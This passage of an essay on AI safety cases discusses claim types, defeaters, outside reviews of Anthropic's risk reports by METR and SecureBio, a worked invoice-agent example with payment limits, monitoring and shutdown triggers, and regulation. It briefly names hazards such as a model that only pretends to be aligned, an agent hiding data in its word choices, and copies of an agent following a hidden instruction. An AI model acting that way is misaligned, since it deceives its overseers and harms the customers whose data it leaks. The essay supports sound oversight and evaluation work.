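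An argument with these faults remains weak even if its conclusion is correct. Suppose that before reading such a report, somebody is 90% sure that the risk is low. If the developer would report low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high, reading the report should make that person only about 92% sure. These numbers are invented, but METR's doubt is about how often the developer would report low risk when the risk is high. The report would be more convincing with evidence that its methods give a different answer in that case.

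METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed with Anthropic partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

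A safety claim based on a model's limited capability is unlikely to last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability requires a test that it fails and a dangerous model would pass. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research can no longer show this because the models do too well on them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or refute. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for a period of months.

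### Safety by design

Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier AI start from a finished model. They argue that a jet engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are one step among many. Developers of frontier AI, by contrast, tend to call a model safe because they tested it before release and found nothing wrong.

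They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the system is retired. It would record which hazards the developers considered, how they changed the training data or methods in response, what risk remained, and who accepted it. Without this record, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. They also find a gap in Goemans and colleagues' template, which gives evidence for its claim about new types of attack but no argument connecting the two.

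A record of this kind would make test results more believable. A model's failure on a test about making nerve agents is stronger evidence that it lacks the knowledge if the developers can show that they removed the relevant chemistry from the training data. But aircraft engineers also have a well-tested theory of how changing a blade affects an engine, and nobody has a comparable theory of how changing the training data affects a language model. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with such systems. Their illustrative case for the goal of no catastrophic impact examines two hazards. The first is a model that only pretends to be aligned, and the second is help with weapons of mass destruction. Even if developers controlled both perfectly, the conclusion would follow only if no other hazard could cause a catastrophe.

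### Seven kinds of claim

Some safety claims about AI can still be defended against all these criticisms because they cover much less of the environment. The table sorts safety claims by the knowledge of the environment needed to defend them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it assumes about the environment | Likeliest defeater | Can anyone defend it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about an artefact | The gateway program passes on only approved replies | The computer runs the program as the proof assumes | A bug in the code around the proved part | Yes, for much software |
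| Safety if a stated model holds | The car stops within 40 m if friction is at least 0.4 and the other listed conditions hold | Nothing, until somebody applies it to a real road | A user who forgets the conditions | Yes, but alone it doesn't make any road safe |
| Safety inside a monitored domain | The car avoids stationary obstacles as long as its monitors raise no alarm | The monitors notice every relevant change in time | A hazard they don't measure | For some vehicles and machines, and for agents with narrow permissions |
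| Failure rate for a population and period | The agent mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 of this quarter's invoices | This quarter's invoices resemble the sample | A new kind of invoice, or an attacker | Yes, for failures that aren't too rare |
| Inability to cause a given harm | The model can't help a non-expert attack a power grid | Tests show all that users could get out of the model | Better tools, or a newer model | For fewer harms each year |
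| Comparison with an alternative | The robotaxi injures fewer people per km than human drivers do | Both face the same conditions, and adding robotaxis doesn't change them | Easier roads for the robotaxi | For robotaxis with long records, but rarely for agents |
| Safety in any environment | The agent will never cause serious harm | Somebody has thought of every route to harm | Any route they missed | No |

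A proof about the gateway can be nearly certain, but it doesn't show whether the company's customers are better off. Showing that also requires claims from other rows.

Comparisons look attractive because they require showing only that a system is safer than what people use now, not that it is safe. Lee and colleagues note, however, that nobody may ever have certified the human or older system used as the baseline. An average can also hide differences in how failures occur. Suppose that clerks leak a customer's details in one task out of 2,000 and the invoice agent does so in one out of 4,000. The agent's leak rate is half the clerks', but the clerks make their mistakes separately, while every copy of the agent may follow the same hidden instruction on the same afternoon. A comparison therefore has to include how many leaks could happen on the worst day as well as the average rate.

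### Looking for defeaters

The most direct way to test any of these claims is to look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. A leak through a shared folder would disprove the claim "no customer data leaves the company". If it turned out instead that nobody had monitored shared folders, the claim might still be true, but ten thousand clean test runs would be much weaker evidence for it.

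Defeaters, or doubts about a safety case's argument, are central to Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing safety cases. The people writing a case record each doubt in it, then refute it with evidence, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the doubt as residual. This kind of argument is called dialectical because it advances through objections and replies.

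The company might answer the objection about shared folders by removing the invoice agent's access to them. A critic could reply that an administrator may restore the access by mistake. If the company then has a program check the permissions every night, data could still leak for up to a day. The company can accept that risk or check every hour. Either way, a later reader will know what it decided and why.

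In its published approach, Waymo similarly expects a safety case to keep changing after release. The company considers hazards from the car's design, its driving and the running of the service, and it assesses how credible the argument and evidence are as well as the results. Driving on public roads then reveals new defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, such as the repeated failure of Waymo's cars to stop for school buses in Austin.

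Outside critics are valuable because they know different things and have no product to release. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report using the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material. Over two months, it asked more than 70 follow-up questions, which Anthropic answered. 春夏冬's article also reports that SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very small but not negligible for known chemical and biological weapons, and low but considerably uncertain for new ones.

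Two teams of critics can roughly estimate how many defeaters both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that every defeater is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If both teams think only of email and web browsing, they will both miss the shared folder, their lists will overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low.

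Defeaters can also change an estimate of performance. Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd give an example in which a detector has a measured recall (the share of relevant objects it finds) of 99.5%, against a target of 98%. Correcting for the defeaters reduces the recall estimate to 98.76%, with a lower confidence bound below the target.

These invented counts for a pedestrian detector give the same figures. The test images contain 400 labelled pedestrians, and the detector finds 398 of them, or 99.5%. With two misses in 400, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true recall is at least 98.4%, which meets the 98% target. A critic then asks whether the labellers missed anyone. A second check finds four more pedestrians, partly hidden behind parked cars, and the detector had found only one of them. Recall is now 399 out of 404, or 98.76%, which is still above 98%. But with five misses the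 lower bound falls to 97.4%, so the manufacturer can no longer claim with 95% confidence that the detector meets its target.

If recall stayed about the same, the manufacturer would need roughly 1,000 carefully labelled pedestrians to make the claim again. More pictures from the same summer streets would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they wouldn't show what the recall is for pedestrians in snow.

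### Rewriting an indefensible claim

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants to claim that "this agent will not cause serious harm". Nobody can defend that for an agent with a browser, a command line and shared folders. With the narrow gateway, the company could replace it with a set of smaller claims. They apply to one version of the agent, working only through the gateway, on disputes of up to €5,000 with 200 approved suppliers, from 1 January to 31 March 2027:

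- The gateway passes on only replies made up of approved sentences and amounts from the two firms' records. The company has a proof for the gateway's code and has tested the layer that connects it to the network.
- The agent can't move more than €5,000 in one dispute or €20,000 in one day. The payment system enforces both limits, and the agent has no access to its settings.
- The agent settles fewer than one dispute in 1,000 wrongly. Staff checked a random sample of 5,000 recent disputes and found one error, which gives an upper limit of 0.095% with 95% confidence.
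- Staff compare all payments with the original records every week, so no more than €140,000 can go wrong before somebody looks.

The claims expire on 31 March, or as soon as anyone changes the language model, the gateway, the permissions or the list of suppliers. The company also commits to switching the agent off if any of these things happens:

- Customer data reaches an outsider by a route other than the gateway.
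- Staff find four wrong settlements among any block of 1,000 disputes.
- Somebody raises a serious defeater that the company can't answer within a week.

The threshold of four errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases in the error rate. If the agent's true error rate is one per 1,000 disputes, it will make four or more errors in a given block only about 2% of the time, so the company will rarely stop a good agent. If the rate has risen to five per 1,000, the company has a 73% chance of detecting the increase within one block, provided that staff notice the errors.

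The company also has to state what the rewritten set of claims leaves out. It doesn't claim that the agent treats suppliers fairly, or that the agent can't encode a little data in its choice of sentences. If the company gives the agent back its browser and command line, it can still defend only the limits on payments, and only if the agent still can't reach the payment system's settings. It would then have no defensible claim about customer data, and could protect the data only by keeping it where the agent can't read it.

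The developer of a frontier model can't define the scope of its safety claims by listing suppliers, but it can state the level of model capability they cover. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. As capabilities become harder to measure, this condition becomes harder to check, so it makes sense to limit the claims by calendar date as well.

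### Too weak, or too reassuring?

One objection to claims like these is that they are too weak to justify using the system, because a list of conditions isn't enough for a manager to decide whether to switch the agent on.

The conditions are enough for the invoice agent. If it settles 40,000 disputes a year and gets at most one in 1,000 wrong, it makes at most 40 errors. Each error costs at most €5,000, so the yearly loss is at most €200,000, as long as the company keeps renewing the claims with new evidence. If the agent saves €600,000 in wages, the company can reasonably use it without knowing whether it is safe in every possible environment.

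This reasoning depends on losses being limited and on the company being able to stop. The objection is much stronger where a harm has no clear upper limit and nobody can undo it. British safety law requires operators to reduce risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues think this principle eases the problem of catastrophic AI risk, where even a tiny probability seems to outweigh everything else. But if the possible loss is effectively infinite, no precaution ever costs too much, so the principle sets no point at which to stop adding them. Conditions for withdrawal don't help either if the harm is immediate, or if the developer has published the model for anyone to copy. As Goemans and colleagues point out, nobody can effectively take an open model offline. A bolder safety claim wouldn't justify release any better in such cases, because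 nobody could support it. The developer has to limit what the system can reach or not release it.

The opposite objection is that conditional claims give false comfort, because people remember that a system was called safe and forget the conditions. Feakins and colleagues report a related complaint from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

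In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its rating of that risk for the worse. Anyone who had relied on the earlier rating had relied on a condition that did not hold.

Better wording can't prevent this, but some conditions can be enforced automatically. The payment system rejects a transfer above €5,000 whether or not anybody remembers the safety case, and the gateway can be set to stop working after 31 March. For other conditions, a company can publish how often they held. A statement that the car met its safety requirement "in all 950 stops without ice" is much less reassuring when readers also see the number of collisions in the other 50 stops. Where a company can neither enforce a condition nor measure how often it holds, as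 with "no attacker has found a new method", the objection still applies, and readers should treat the claim as covering only the attacks that somebody has tested.

### What regulators require

Regulators already ask for the more modest kinds of claim. The UN rules on driverless vehicles, for example, require a comparison with a competent human driver, and only within a stated operational design domain. A manufacturer must also show that it manages safety well as an organisation, and must report how its vehicles perform on the road.

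The regulation adopted in June isn't in force yet. Under the 1958 treaty on vehicle approval, countries have six months after notification to object. The United States isn't a party to that treaty and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The closest thing to a required safety case for general-purpose AI is in the European Union's 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must explain in a report why those risks are acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are in effect its defeaters.

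In the United States, companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors and evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor").

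Anthropic went further with METR in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, except for a few categories such as customer data and the design of its models. The staff can publish their analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain kinds of information, and it decides what counts as such, but METR may state publicly what access it actually had. There is no common standard yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each company negotiates these terms with its own evaluators.
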